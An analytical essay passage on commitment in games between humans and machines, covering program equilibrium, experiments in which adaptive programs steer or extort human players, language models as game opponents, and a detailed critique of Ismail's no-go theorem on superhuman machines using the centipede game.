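### Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment

A driver who could commit to "I go straight unless you have also thrown away your wheel" would avoid the crash. But the other driver might make the same commitment, and then each commitment would depend on the other. Programs that can read each other offer a way to solve this problem.

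Moshe Tennenholtz's "program equilibrium" applies this idea to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before choosing. The program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise (described in DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*). With the usual payoffs, two players who submit this program get 3 each. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because a player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1.

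The program is fragile because it defects against an opponent whose program has the same rule but one extra space. Caspar Oesterheld later designed a more tolerant program, which cooperates with a small fixed probability and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. If that probability is 5 per cent, two such programs run about 20 nested simulations on average before one of them cooperates, and each earlier simulation then copies that cooperation. A program that always defects against it averages 5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95 = 1.2, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation. The two programs don't have to match, but each must be able to run the other.

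Kalai and colleagues generalised Tennenholtz's approach in what they called a commitment folk theorem. A folk theorem in game theory shows that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Here, each player uses a device that carries out an agreed plan if the other devices are the expected ones, and punishes otherwise. In a two-player game, this can support any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least as much as the other could limit them to.

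In the U-and-D game, the machine must get at least 2 and the human at least 0.5. Among the arrangements that meet these conditions and can't be improved for both players, the payoffs total 4 and the machine gets between 3 and 3.5. The refusing human's preferred outcome is at one end of this range, where the machine gets 3 and the human gets 1. The machine's best squeeze is at the other end, with payoffs of 3.5 and 0.5. Both outcomes are equilibria under conditional commitment, which doesn't determine which one occurs. If the machine submits a program that demands 3.5 and the human submits one that demands 1, each program meets an unexpected opponent and punishes it. So the race can start again over which program to submit.

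Agreeing on the target beforehand would solve this, and Schelling describes a mediator who might help. Each side privately gives the mediator an offer, and the mediator announces only whether the two are compatible. He says a computing machine could do this job. The two sides can then learn that their positions conflict before they commit, though each may submit exaggerated offers to find out how far the other will go.

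### Sharing a secret only with a safe partner

Private information also makes agreement harder, because one side may have to reveal something that the other could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries disputing territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and country 2 either accepts it or goes to war. Country 2 may be strong or weak, and country 1 can't tell which.

Suppose the territory is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. Country 2 wins 80 per cent of the time if it is strong and 40 per cent if it is weak, so war is worth 70 or 30 to it. If country 1 thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that its opponent is strong, it offers 30 and keeps 70 most of the time. Including the occasional war, country 1 averages 64, whereas offering enough to satisfy a strong opponent would leave it with only 30. A strong country 2 therefore fights. If it could prove its strength,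 the two could agree to give it 80, and each would be 10 better off than in a war.

Country 2 could invite inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack, so country 2 may prefer war to an inspection. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a device that reveals the information only if the other side's device is already bound to use it in the agreed way. Here, country 2 would admit inspectors only if country 1 had bound itself to offer 80 to a strong opponent and not to attack the weak point.

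DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support every feasible outcome in which each player, given their private information, expects at least the payoff the others could hold them to. This includes outcomes with no waste. If several players have to punish one who deviates, they share their private information with each other but not with the deviator. DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how to build the devices as programs, though in the resulting equilibrium a player might still gain a tiny amount by deviating.

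The assumptions are demanding. A player can withhold information but can't fake it, everyone starts from the same beliefs about what the others might know, and nobody can alter a device after submitting it. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the result as an upper limit on cooperation and say that existing systems lacked these abilities. A human would also need a way to take part, probably by submitting a program, since a machine can't read a person's intentions the way it reads code.

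### Making the collision less harmful

Oesterheld and Conitzer have proposed a remedy that doesn't require the two sides to agree on who should get what. Suppose two owners each send a program to play a game and don't know how the programs will play it. The owners may still be able to change the programs' instructions so that, however the programs would have played, neither owner ends up worse off and sometimes both do better. They call this a safe Pareto improvement. (A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.)

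In Chicken, the owners might install automatic brakes that prevent a crash at the last moment, and agree that each will pay a fine worth 2 whenever the brakes are needed. Every other outcome stays the same. If the programs choose as they would have without the brakes, each owner loses 2 instead of 1,000, and neither has to give way.

But the programs must go on choosing as if a crash still had a payoff of −1,000. If they take the brakes into account, they are playing Chicken with c = 2. In the mixed equilibrium, they then go straight half the time instead of one time in a thousand, and each owner's average payoff falls from −0.001 to −0.5. Collisions become 250,000 times more common, which outweighs the 500-fold reduction in the harm from each one.

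## What do people do when a machine leads?

In Pita and colleagues' treasure hunt, some players could see the program's exact odds on the screen. People usually know far less about a machine that has moved first, and have to work out its strategy from what happens to them. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden studied an extreme case in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023; final version in *Scientific Reports*, 2025). Their participants saw only a bar that showed how well they were doing themselves, never the machine's actions or how well it was doing.

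### A game with a hidden opponent

Each participant moved a cursor left or right, which set a number h between −1 and 1. The machine set a number m. Both sides had costs instead of payoffs, so lower is better:

- human's cost: ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125
- machine's cost: ½m² + h² − hm

The human's ideal is h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's ideal is h = 0 and m = 0. The researchers chose these cost functions so that different kinds of play would leave the cursor in clearly different places.

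| Outcome | h | m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human leads, machine best-responds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each correctly guesses how the other reacts | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine commits to its best single number | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Machine commits to its best response rule | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

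The experiments covered every row except the one with a single number. Three separate groups of 20 people, recruited online, each faced a different program. Everyone received $2 however well they did, and their only instruction was to keep the bar as small as possible.

### Why a fast machine hands over the lead

The machine's best reply in this game is to match the human's number. Sixty times a second, one program moved m a fixed fraction of the way to h. The researchers tried seven fractions, from 0, where m stayed at −0.2, to 1, where m always equalled h.

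When the machine kept m fixed, people settled close to −0.2, the Nash equilibrium. When the machine matched them instantly, they settled close to 0.2, where the human's cost is slightly more than half of what it is at the Nash equilibrium. The machine's cost is the same at both points, so it gained nothing by responding instantly.

Suppose both numbers are at −0.2 and the human moves the cursor to −0.1. If m stays put, the human's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, so they move back. If m follows at once, the cost falls to 0.116, so they keep going until they reach 0.2. The human doesn't need to know there is a machine, because the height of the bar already includes its reply. A machine that always best-responds is therefore the follower, even though its designers fixed its program first.

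This also shows that people responded to the total effect of a move, including the machine's response. If they had adjusted the cursor as though m were fixed, the machine's speed would not have mattered, because only the Nash equilibrium would have been a resting point.

A patient person could have led a slow machine too. At the slowest speed above zero, the program took about four seconds to close half the gap, and each trial lasted 40 seconds. If someone had held the cursor at 0.2, the machine would have adjusted to it well before the trial ended. People mostly ended up near −0.2 at that speed, presumably because they judged each move by its immediate effect on the bar. One participant commented that the task was "abusable if you kept your cursor still".

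*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found the same shift when the human, the machine or both controlled two numbers, with 30 people in each version. Another 30 people were also shown shaded dots around the cursor that indicated what the cost would be at nearby positions. This moved people back towards the Nash equilibrium, and at a moderate machine speed their costs went up.

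The dots were accurate only for the machine's action at that instant, so they pointed towards positions that would have been better if the machine had kept that action. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the dots more when the machine was slow and its reactions were harder to anticipate. Extra information about a machine can evidently hurt if it leaves out how the machine will respond.

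### When better guesses cost the machine more

A different program tried to learn how people react. Its response rule made m a straight-line function of h, starting with m = h. In each pair of 20-second trials, it shifted the line up or down slightly and measured how far the cursor moved in response. It then calculated its best rule against a human who reacts that way and repeated the process ten times.

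In theory, the first measurement shows that the human moves 0.2 units left for every unit the machine moves right. If that reaction were fixed, the machine could lower its cost from 0.0200 to about 0.0195 by making its line steeper, so that it moves 7/6 as far as the human instead of exactly as far.

But the human would like m to be large, and a steeper line raises m more for each step they take to the right. Their best answer therefore moves from 0.2 to about 0.24, and the machine's cost rises to about 0.031. The machine measures again, finds a different reaction, and makes its line steeper still. The process settles when the machine moves about 1.35 times as far as the human. By then each side's estimate of how the other reacts is correct, but the machine's cost has more than doubled and the human's has fallen from 0.080 to 0.060.

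The machine goes wrong because it treats the human's reaction as a fixed trait, when that reaction partly depends on the machine's own rule. A leader would predict how the human will react after the rule changes.

People moved in the direction the theory predicts. Their average final position was significantly to the right of 0.2, though still below 0.28. The slopes of both sides' reactions ended up statistically indistinguishable from the predicted ones.

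### Steering people to the machine's optimum

The third program had no model of the human. It tried two slightly different slopes in each pair of trials, compared its own costs, and adjusted the slope in the direction that lowered them. Its adjustments therefore reflected how people responded to each rule.

After ten adjustments, both numbers averaged close to 0, the machine's ideal. The theory predicts a slope of 5/11, meaning the machine moves a little less than half as far as the human. Near 0, each unit the human moves to the right adds 2/15 to their cost directly. It also raises m by 5/11, which lowers their cost by 22/75 × 5/11, or 2/15. These effects cancel, so no small move in either direction shortens the bar. This is a reverse Stackelberg outcome, which a machine can also bring about by announcing its replies, though here it announced nothing.

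With only 20 people, the results match the theory a little loosely. The final slope differed significantly from its theoretical value, and the final positions and the machine's final cost came close to doing so (p = 0.06 and 0.07, against a threshold of 0.05). However, Chasnov and colleagues got similar results when they started the program from a different rule, when they gave the machine each of nine different ideals, and when they used differently shaped costs.

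They describe the program as effectively controlling people's actions while people responded optimally. That fairly describes where the cursor went, but it may suggest more harm than there was. The human's cost at the machine's ideal is 0.096, which is higher than the 0.080 when the human leads but much lower than the 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium.

The experiment also didn't test whether people would resist. The machine kept to one rule during each trial, long enough for participants to find their best response, but nothing on the screen showed them the rule or who gained from it. They would have lost no money by refusing and would only have seen a taller bar. Had they known about the rule, they could have exploited the fact that the program kept learning. If a human holds the cursor at 0.2 whatever happens, the machine's cost is lowest when it matches them. The program would then have stayed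 close to its starting rule, and the human's cost would have stayed near 0.080. This refusal works because the program adapts to it. Against a machine permanently committed to a slope of 5/11, holding the cursor at 0.2 would raise the human's cost from 0.096 to 0.112 without changing the machine's rule.

### Extortion against people who can see it

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people can see what both sides earn. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched each participant with either an extortionate or a generous program. The extortionate programs earned more than every person they played, as the theory predicts. But they earned less than the generous programs because people refused to cooperate fully with them. This refusal reduced the extortionate programs' earnings more than it reduced people's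 own.

Extortion earns a program more than mutual cooperation only if the human cooperates often enough. Under the usual payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. An extortionate program can hold its gain above 1 at three times the human's. If the human cooperates at random in two thirds of the rounds, this program averages exactly 3 and the human averages 1.67. If the human cooperates less than that, the program earns less than it would from mutual cooperation.

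The programs were committed to fixed probabilities, so refusing couldn't win anyone better terms. But people could learn about the rule only by playing against it, so some may have refused in the hope of changing their opponent's behavior. Others may have been willing to accept a lower payoff to deny an unfair opponent its profit. Both motives produce the same behavior. Hilbe and colleagues attribute the refusals to a strong concern for fairness.

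*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports that when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer, they eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. This would make sense if people refuse to cooperate partly to influence their opponent, and stop refusing once they realise they can't. It would also make sense if people mind less about being exploited by a machine.

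### What makes extortion stick between people

In several later experiments, people played each other without being committed to a rule, so the results show what can take the place of a commitment.

One substitute is power over the other player. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), one member of each group could sometimes replace a partner. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 behaved as extortioners. They cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds and their partners in 59 per cent. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 cents for those who had the same power but didn't extort. The extortioners' partners got 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. These partners could lose their place if they refused to go along, a risk that Hilbe's participants didn't face.

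Another is an outside reward for winning. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) offered some players a €10 bonus for coming out ahead. Before the bonus was counted, the extortioners earned less over 49 rounds than generous players in a version that offered no bonus, but the bonus put them well ahead. Although their partners often gave up earnings to defect in protest, the extortioners did not become more cooperative towards the end, and in one version most became less so. Defecting in protest can only change the behaviour of someone who loses by it overall, and the bonus more than covered the extortioners' losses.

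Whether people succeed at extortion also depends on the structure of the game. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) compared social dilemmas in which extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium with others in which it can't. People tried to extort in both, but they succeeded only where giving in and extorting were best responses to each other, a limit that a committed program doesn't face. In the other games, their attempts just destroyed cooperation.

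People may also want an extortioner to represent them. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), groups had to reach a shared target through elected representatives. Voters favoured representatives who got the other groups to contribute while holding back their own contributions. People who choose a program to bargain for them face the same temptation.

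### Take-it-or-leave-it offers from a computer

In an ultimatum game, the proposer leads simply by making an offer. The responder knows exactly how much is offered and gives up that amount by refusing.

People reject fewer low offers from computers than from other people. In 2003 Alan Sanfey and colleagues had 19 people respond to proposed divisions of $10, some supposedly from other people and some from a computer. Participants turned down offers of $1 or $2 significantly more often when they believed a person had made them. The experimenters had set all the offers in advance, so only participants' beliefs about the source differed.

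Rejecting a computer's offer punishes nobody if no one receives its share, so this experiment leaves open whether people were lenient towards the machine or just saw no point in refusing. An earlier study by Sally Blount (1995) separates these explanations. She asked people for the smallest part of $10 they would accept, and another participant would always get the rest if they accepted.

| Who chose the division | Smallest acceptable share, on average |
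|---|---|
| The participant who would get the rest | about $2.90 |
| A third person with nothing at stake | about $2.10 |
| A computer, at random | about $1.20 |

A person profited from a low offer in all three cases, yet people demanded less than half as much when the computer had drawn the offer. They seem to object mainly to someone choosing to treat them badly, and much less to another person ending up with more.

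A credible threat to refuse is one of the human's main defences against a machine that leads. If resentment makes that threat credible, a machine that provokes less resentment can safely offer less. But in Blount's experiment the computer's offers were set by lottery, and it had no owner who would profit from a low one. A program that somebody wrote to keep as much as possible is more like a self-interested human proposer, at least to a responder who thinks about where it came from. Blount's results don't settle how people would treat such a program.

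### A machine that talks

A machine that can't commit may still benefit from saying what it intends to do. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) built a learning program for repeated games that could tell its partner its intentions. Its fixed list of messages is dated now that language models exist, but the experiment is still useful because the researchers could switch the messages on and off.

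The researchers first compared 25 existing algorithms in a large collection of games with two actions per player. One of them, Bully, acts like a Stackelberg leader, sticking to demands that an adapting partner does best to accept. It did well against partners that gave in, and had the highest average payoff in games of 50,000 rounds. But it did badly against some partners that didn't give in, and came only 20th when the researchers ranked the algorithms by their worst results.

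S++ performed best overall. It chooses among simpler strategies and drops those that earn less than it has come to expect. In Chicken, it first tries to bully its partner. It switches to a fair arrangement if the partner is another copy of S++, which doesn't give in, and learns to submit if the partner is Bully. Standing firm is therefore worthwhile against S++, though not against a fixed extortioner.

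S++ did poorly with people, however. In four games of at least 50 rounds, it and its human partners reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. People did no better with each other. Crandall and colleagues then built S#, a version that could send messages at the start of each round to propose a plan, threaten or complain, and could take its partner's proposals into account.

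In the final study, 66 people played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a turn-taking game without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether people played each other or S#. Neither side had to do what it said, so the messages were announcements, not commitments. S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and people sent more praise, but many participants still couldn't tell S# from a person.

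Pairs of S# programs cooperated more reliably than any pair that included a person. S# usually carried out the plans it proposed and rarely abandoned cooperation once it was established. A sizeable share of the people broke their word, and many defected after a run of cooperation, almost always to their own loss. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had kept their word and kept cooperating as S# did, human pairs would have done nearly as well as pairs of programs.

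### Language models as opponents

Experiments with language models have mostly examined what people expect of the models, not what happens when a model leads. In one that Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes reported in 2025, people played a guessing game for money against other people and against language models. Everyone names a number, and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. Players who reason more steps ahead name lower numbers, and in the Nash equilibrium everyone names zero.

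People chose lower numbers against the models than against other people, and more of them chose zero. The change came mainly from participants who were good at strategic reasoning. They said they chose this way because the models could reason and, more surprisingly, because they expected the models to cooperate. All players chose at the same time, so no model had committed to a move first. Still, these participants trusted a model more than another person to do what it was supposed to do, which would help a machine that moves first.

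Elif Akata and colleagues, also in 2025, had people play repeated games with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model from 2023. In one game, the two players preferred different options but both wanted to choose the same one. The obvious solution is to take turns, but GPT-4 was bad at this and tended to keep choosing its own favourite. It did better when the researchers prompted it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, and people then coordinated with it more successfully. Repeating the same choice is in effect an attempt to lead, but without a visible commitment, the other player can't tell it from a failure to understand the game.

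It also matters whom the model is acting for. In an experiment with 3,552 people, published in 2025, Fabian Dvorak and colleagues let ChatGPT decide for one player, who still received the earnings, in several two-player games, including the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma. The other players were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative than when a human made the decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply go easier on machines.

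The drop disappeared when participants were unsure whether they faced a person or ChatGPT. This is a problem for an owner who wants to lead, because showing people that a program is bound to its strategy may make them less willing to cooperate.

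## Does strategic unpredictability rule out a machine that is superhuman in every game?

Mehmet Ismail argues that a machine cannot be superhuman in every game if its human opponent is unpredictable, knows its strategy and best-responds to it. He introduced Strategic Unpredictability to help prove this. He calls the result a no-go theorem, a term physicists use for a proof that something is impossible under given assumptions. Whether the theorem holds depends mostly on how we define beating someone in a game where both sides can gain, and little on unpredictability.

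### The contest and the four assumptions

The theorem is about two-player games in which the players take turns and see every earlier move. Because a game may favour one side, the human and the machine play it twice, once in each role, and then repeat this pair of games any number of times. Ismail calls this a repeated contest and compares it to a chess championship, where each player plays White equally often.

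Ismail has defined "outperform" in two ways. In the 2022 draft, one side outperforms the other if the strategies they actually use give it a higher expected total, however many times they repeat the contest. In the 2023 version, one side outperforms the other if it has some strategy that would put it ahead, given what the other side is doing, even if it doesn't use that strategy.

A machine is superhuman if it meets three conditions:

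- It outperforms the human in at least one game.
- The human doesn't outperform it in any game.
- In every game, there is some human strategy against which the machine gets at least the sample average, which is what people get when they play the game with each other, averaged over both roles.

The third condition keeps out machines that stay level by ruining both sides. In the draft, experts on each game had to judge that the machine's strategy was not below average. The 2023 version replaces their judgement with a formula. If people have played game G n times, and u₁ʲ and u₂ʲ are the two payoffs in the jth play, the sample average is

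μ(G) = (1/2n) Σⱼ (u₁ʲ + u₂ʲ).

Superhuman Machine assumes that the machine meets all three conditions. Access to Machine's Strategy (called Machine Strategy in the 2024 journal version) means that the human takes the machine's strategy as given at every point of every game. Rationality means that the human best-responds to that strategy. Strategic Unpredictability means that the human is free to depart from whatever strategy the machine predicts.

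Instead of that last assumption, the draft used "Freedom of the Mind", under which only the human controls or has access to the human's brain. Ismail's proof needed only that the machine may not digitally clone the brain to predict its decisions. This rule restricts how the machine makes its prediction. A machine that works out the human's choice from the payoffs does not clone the brain, so it seems to comply with the draft's rule even if it predicts perfectly.

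### The centipede game

Ismail's proof uses the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. The payoffs below come from a version by Robert Aumann that has four turns, or nodes.

| How the game ends | First mover | Second mover |
|---|---|---|
| First mover stops at node 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second mover stops at node 2 | 1 | 4 |
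| First mover stops at node 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Second mover stops at node 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

In longer versions, both payoffs keep rising by 2 every two nodes. At node 4, the second mover prefers 6 to 5 and stops. The first mover foresees this and stops at node 3, to get 4 instead of 3. The same reasoning applies at nodes 2 and 1, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium the first mover stops at once and the players get 2 and 1. Every other Nash equilibrium also ends at node 1.

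People rarely play this way. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the first experiments in 1992, with a total prize that doubled at each step. Only 37 of their 662 games ended at the first node, and in 23 games nobody ever stopped. In 2016 Eva Krockow, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford reviewed nearly all the published experiments. They found that most people stop at their first opportunity if the total stays constant but continue if it grows, and that with a growing total they tend to stop later in longer games. In games with steadily growing payoffs, the lowest average stopping node they found was 0.4 times the length of the game.

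The answer may depend on who plays. In a 2009 study by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij, chess grandmasters facing other chess players always stopped at the first node. Two years later, Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found that chess players almost never did. If Ismail took his sample average from the 2009 grandmasters, it would be only 1.5, and a machine could reach it by stopping at the first node.

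### The proof

Suppose all four assumptions hold and the two sides play a long centipede game with m nodes.

1. If the machine's solution has both sides best-responding at every node, both stop at every node. The machine then gets at most 2, which is less than people average, so it isn't superhuman.
2. If the machine moves first and stops at once with a probability above 3/4, its expected payoff is below 2 × 0.75 + (m + 2) × 0.25, or 2 + 0.25m, even if everything after that goes perfectly. Ismail puts the sample average above 0.8m − 0.5, which is more than this in any game of at least six nodes. So a superhuman machine has to continue at the first node at least a quarter of the time.
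3. The human knows the machine's strategy and best-responds to it, without randomising.
4. The machine's strategy is not a best response to the human's. Ismail gives two reasons for this: the machine cannot predict the human, and if both sides were best-responding, the game would end at the first node, which he has already excluded.
5. The human therefore gets more than the machine in both roles, because whoever stops the game gets more than the other player.
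6. So the human outperforms the machine, which contradicts the assumption that it is superhuman.

The 3/4 figure comes from the role in which the human moves second. A human who stops at the first opportunity is 3 ahead if the machine continued and 1 behind if it stopped, so the human is ahead on average if the machine stops less than three quarters of the time.

The sample average in step 2 is miscalculated. Ismail's payoff formulas number each player's own turns, but he applies them as if they numbered all the nodes in the game. In a ten-node game, 40 per cent of the way through is node 4, where the payoffs are 3 and 6. Their average is 4.5, but his formula gives 7.5. The correct bound is 0.4m + 0.5, so step 2 needs at least twelve nodes instead of six. The error matters little because the proof needs only one game that works.

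Step 5 has a more serious problem, but it is easier to see after looking at what each assumption contributes.

### Are all four assumptions needed?

Ismail claims that the theorem is "tight", meaning that any three of the four assumptions are consistent with each other. If the machine doesn't have to be superhuman, nothing restricts its behaviour. A human without access best-responds to a possibly mistaken belief about the machine. An irrational human may pick a losing strategy. If the human is predictable, the machine "might be able to program" the human's brain, foresee the choice and best-respond to it. King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) concludes that if any one of the three human conditions fails, an artificial general intelligence may outperform the human in all possible games.

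Ismail says the three assumptions "may" be consistent, but he shows only that his own argument for a contradiction no longer works. To prove that they are consistent, he would have to describe a machine that satisfies all three in every game.

He doesn't quite show even that for a predictable human. Access and Rationality still hold, so the human best-responds to the machine. If the machine also foresees the human's choice and best-responds to it, both are best-responding, so the first mover stops at once. By step 1, the machine then gets less than people get on average. Prediction therefore doesn't make the machine any more superhuman here, at least if it uses the prediction to best-respond.

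Step 4 doesn't require unpredictability either, because Ismail's second reason is sufficient. The freedom to do something else also doesn't make a rational human hard to predict, since the machine can calculate the human's best response from the payoffs, at least when there is only one.

One could also read the assumption more strongly, as saying that the human actually departs from the machine's prediction. It then conflicts with Access and Rationality whenever the machine predicts the best response, whether or not the machine is superhuman. The three assumptions are consistent only if the machine can't work out what a rational person will do.

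### A best response that leaves the human behind

Step 5 assumes that a best-responding human is the one who stops the game. This can fail if the machine randomises. Suppose the machine moves second in the four-node game, always continues at node 2, and stops at node 4 with probability 0.6. At node 3 the human can stop and get 4, or continue and get 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2 on average, so the best response is to continue. The machine then averages 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6, so the human averages 1.4 less than the machine despite best-responding.

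If the human stops at node 3 instead, the human gets 4 and the machine gets 3. The human is then ahead of the machine, but gets 0.2 less than by continuing.

The machine isn't best-responding here, as Ismail says in step 4. It would get 6 by stopping for certain at node 4. It can still come out ahead without best-responding, because it gains from a mixed commitment that makes continuing just worthwhile for the human.

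When the roles are swapped, the machine can continue at node 1 and stop with probability 0.6 at node 3. The human gets 4 by stopping at node 2 and an average of 4.2 by waiting until node 4. If the human waits, the machine averages 3.6, so the human is ahead, though by less than the machine was in the other game.

| | Human best-responds | Human stops one turn earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Machine moves second, 4 nodes | human 4.2, machine 5.6 | human 4, machine 3 |
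| Machine moves first, 4 nodes | human 4.2, machine 3.6 | human 4, machine 1 |
| Both games, 4 nodes | human 8.4, machine 9.2 | human 8, machine 4 |
| Both games, 100 nodes | human 200.4, machine 201.2 | human 200, machine 196 |

In any game with an even number of nodes, four or more, the machine can continue until its last turn and then stop with probability 0.6. Against a human who best-responds, it finishes 0.8 ahead over the two roles. It never stops at the first node, so it satisfies step 2. In the 100-node game, it can also get a payoff of at least 100.8 in each role, and people could average more than that only if nearly all of them continued to the end.

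The result doesn't depend on Aumann's slightly uneven payoffs. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) uses a more regular definition, in which the larger payoff rises at every step and the gap between the players never shrinks. In one four-node game that fits this definition, whoever stops at node t gets t + 1 and the other player gets t − 1. If neither stops, the first mover gets 6 and the second gets 4. With the same odds of stopping, the machine is ahead in both roles, getting 4.6 to the human's 4.2 when it moves second and 3.6 to 3.2 when it moves first.

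### Which definition of outperformance?

The draft's definition depends only on the strategies the two sides actually use. A rational human plays a best response and finishes 0.8 behind the machine, so the centipede game produces no contradiction and the draft's proof fails.

Under the 2023 definition, the human outperforms the machine, because stopping one turn earlier would put the human ahead. In fact a much simpler strategy is enough. Suppose the human stops at the first opportunity in both roles, and the machine stops at once with probability p when it moves first. The human is 1 ahead in one game and 3 − 4p ahead on average in the other, for a total lead of 4 − 4p. This is positive unless the machine is certain to stop at once, and a machine that does so gets only 2 in that role, less than people average. (Ismail's proof applies the third condition to each role separately, and I follow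 that reading here.)

So no machine can be superhuman in the 2023 sense, and Ismail's conclusion is right. But this argument doesn't use Access, Rationality or Strategic Unpredictability. The winning strategy only has to exist, and the human doesn't have to know about it, want to use it or be hard to predict. The theorem is therefore not tight, because the contradiction remains even if we drop any of the three assumptions about the human.

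Oddly, the 2023 definition also implies that if both players plan to continue to the end, each outperforms the other, because either could get ahead by stopping early.

A human can also finish ahead of the machine without earning the most possible. Against the machine in the 100-node games, a human who stops at the first opportunity gets 6 in total and the machine gets 2. By best-responding, the human would get 200.4 but finish 0.8 behind. Few people would give up 194 points to finish 4 ahead, though a human who stops just one turn earlier than the best response also finishes ahead and gives up only 0.4 points.

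Comparing the two sides' payoffs is questionable unless both are in the same units, such as money. Tripling the first mover's payoffs in the four-node game changes nobody's incentives, but it brings the totals to 16.8 for the human and 16.4 for the machine, which had been ahead.

### A better game for the theorem

A game with only two moves supports Ismail's conclusion more strongly. The first mover can play safe, which gives both players 2, or trust the second mover. If trusted, the second mover can share, which gives both players 3, or take, which gives the second mover 4 and the first mover 0.

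Suppose half of all pairs of people trust and share, so the sample average is 2.5. A machine that moves first must trust at least half the time to have any chance of averaging 2.5. A best-responding human always takes, and so finishes at least 2 ahead on average. When the machine moves second, the human trusts it only if it shares at least two thirds of the time, which limits the machine's lead to 4/3. Over both roles, the best-responding human is therefore at least 2/3 ahead and outperforms the machine under either definition.

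This version needs Access and Rationality, but it still doesn't depend on unpredictability. The machine can't avoid the result even though it can foresee every one of these responses. It might avoid it if it could link the rounds of a long contest, for example by refusing to trust a human who took in the previous round. The argument also relies on people cooperating fairly often. If fewer than a third of pairs reached the sharing outcome, the machine could trust rarely enough to stay ahead.

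### Guarding human data and opening the machine

Ismail draws policy recommendations from the theorem. In the draft, he calls for strict regulation of digital brain cloning, a ban on superhuman machines' access to the brain, and wide, if not public, access to research on such machines. In the milder 2023 version, he recommends controlling access to "specific human data" and letting selected policymakers and researchers see the research. The abstract of the 2024 version in *Mathematical Social Sciences* gives no policy advice, and in the announcement from King's College London he leaves it to policymakers to decide how far such a machine would serve society.

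Guarding data makes sense for games like matching pennies, where a machine gains by predicting a particular person's moves. It would have helped little in the centipede game, where the machine chose its odds from the payoff table, assuming that the human prefers 4.2 to 4. Ismail suggests that if the brain works by quantum mechanics, the physical law against copying unknown quantum states might protect unpredictability, but that wouldn't help in the centipede game either.

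Data about what people want may matter more than data about how they think. If the machine in the four-node game were less sure of the human's payoffs, it might stop at node 4 only 40 per cent of the time, to leave a margin for error. The human would then average 4.8 by continuing.

Access is harder to provide than the advice suggests. The theorem requires the person playing to know the machine's strategy at every point of every game. Researchers who can study how a machine works can give its users that knowledge only if they can tell users what the program will do and ensure that the owner doesn't change it. Inspecting the machine also takes effort or money, and that alone can undo a commitment.

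Where letting the human see the machine's commitment changes the outcome, it can help either side, and in the centipede game it helps both. If the human couldn't see the commitment, the machine would do best to stop for certain at node 4, and the usual backward reasoning would return the payoffs to 2 and 1. But in the U-and-D game, showing the human the machine's odds reduces the human's payoff from 1 to about 0.5. A regulator who wants to protect people would have to look at people's payoffs, not only at whether the machine is ahead.

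### Optimin

Ismail (2019) also developed a way to judge play that doesn't depend on who is ahead. In *One for all, all for one*, players can tacitly agree on a pair of strategies, which either may then break. Each player values the agreement by the lowest payoff they could get if they kept to it while the other player either kept to it too or deviated profitably. An agreement is an "optimin" if no alternative raises one player's worst case without lowering the other's.

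In his example, both players choose among the same three actions, here called A, B and C. The same table gives each player's own payoff.

| Player's own action | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **B** | 105 | 95 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 210 | 5 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose C and each gets 5. If they instead agree to both play A, either player's only profitable switch is to B, which still leaves the other with 100. Switching to C would leave the other with nothing, but the player who switched would also lose 100, so Ismail disregards it. Each player's worst case is therefore 100, and both playing A is the only optimin in single actions.

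His rule is that players do not harm themselves to harm others. That excludes refusal, such as answering D with L in the U-and-D game.

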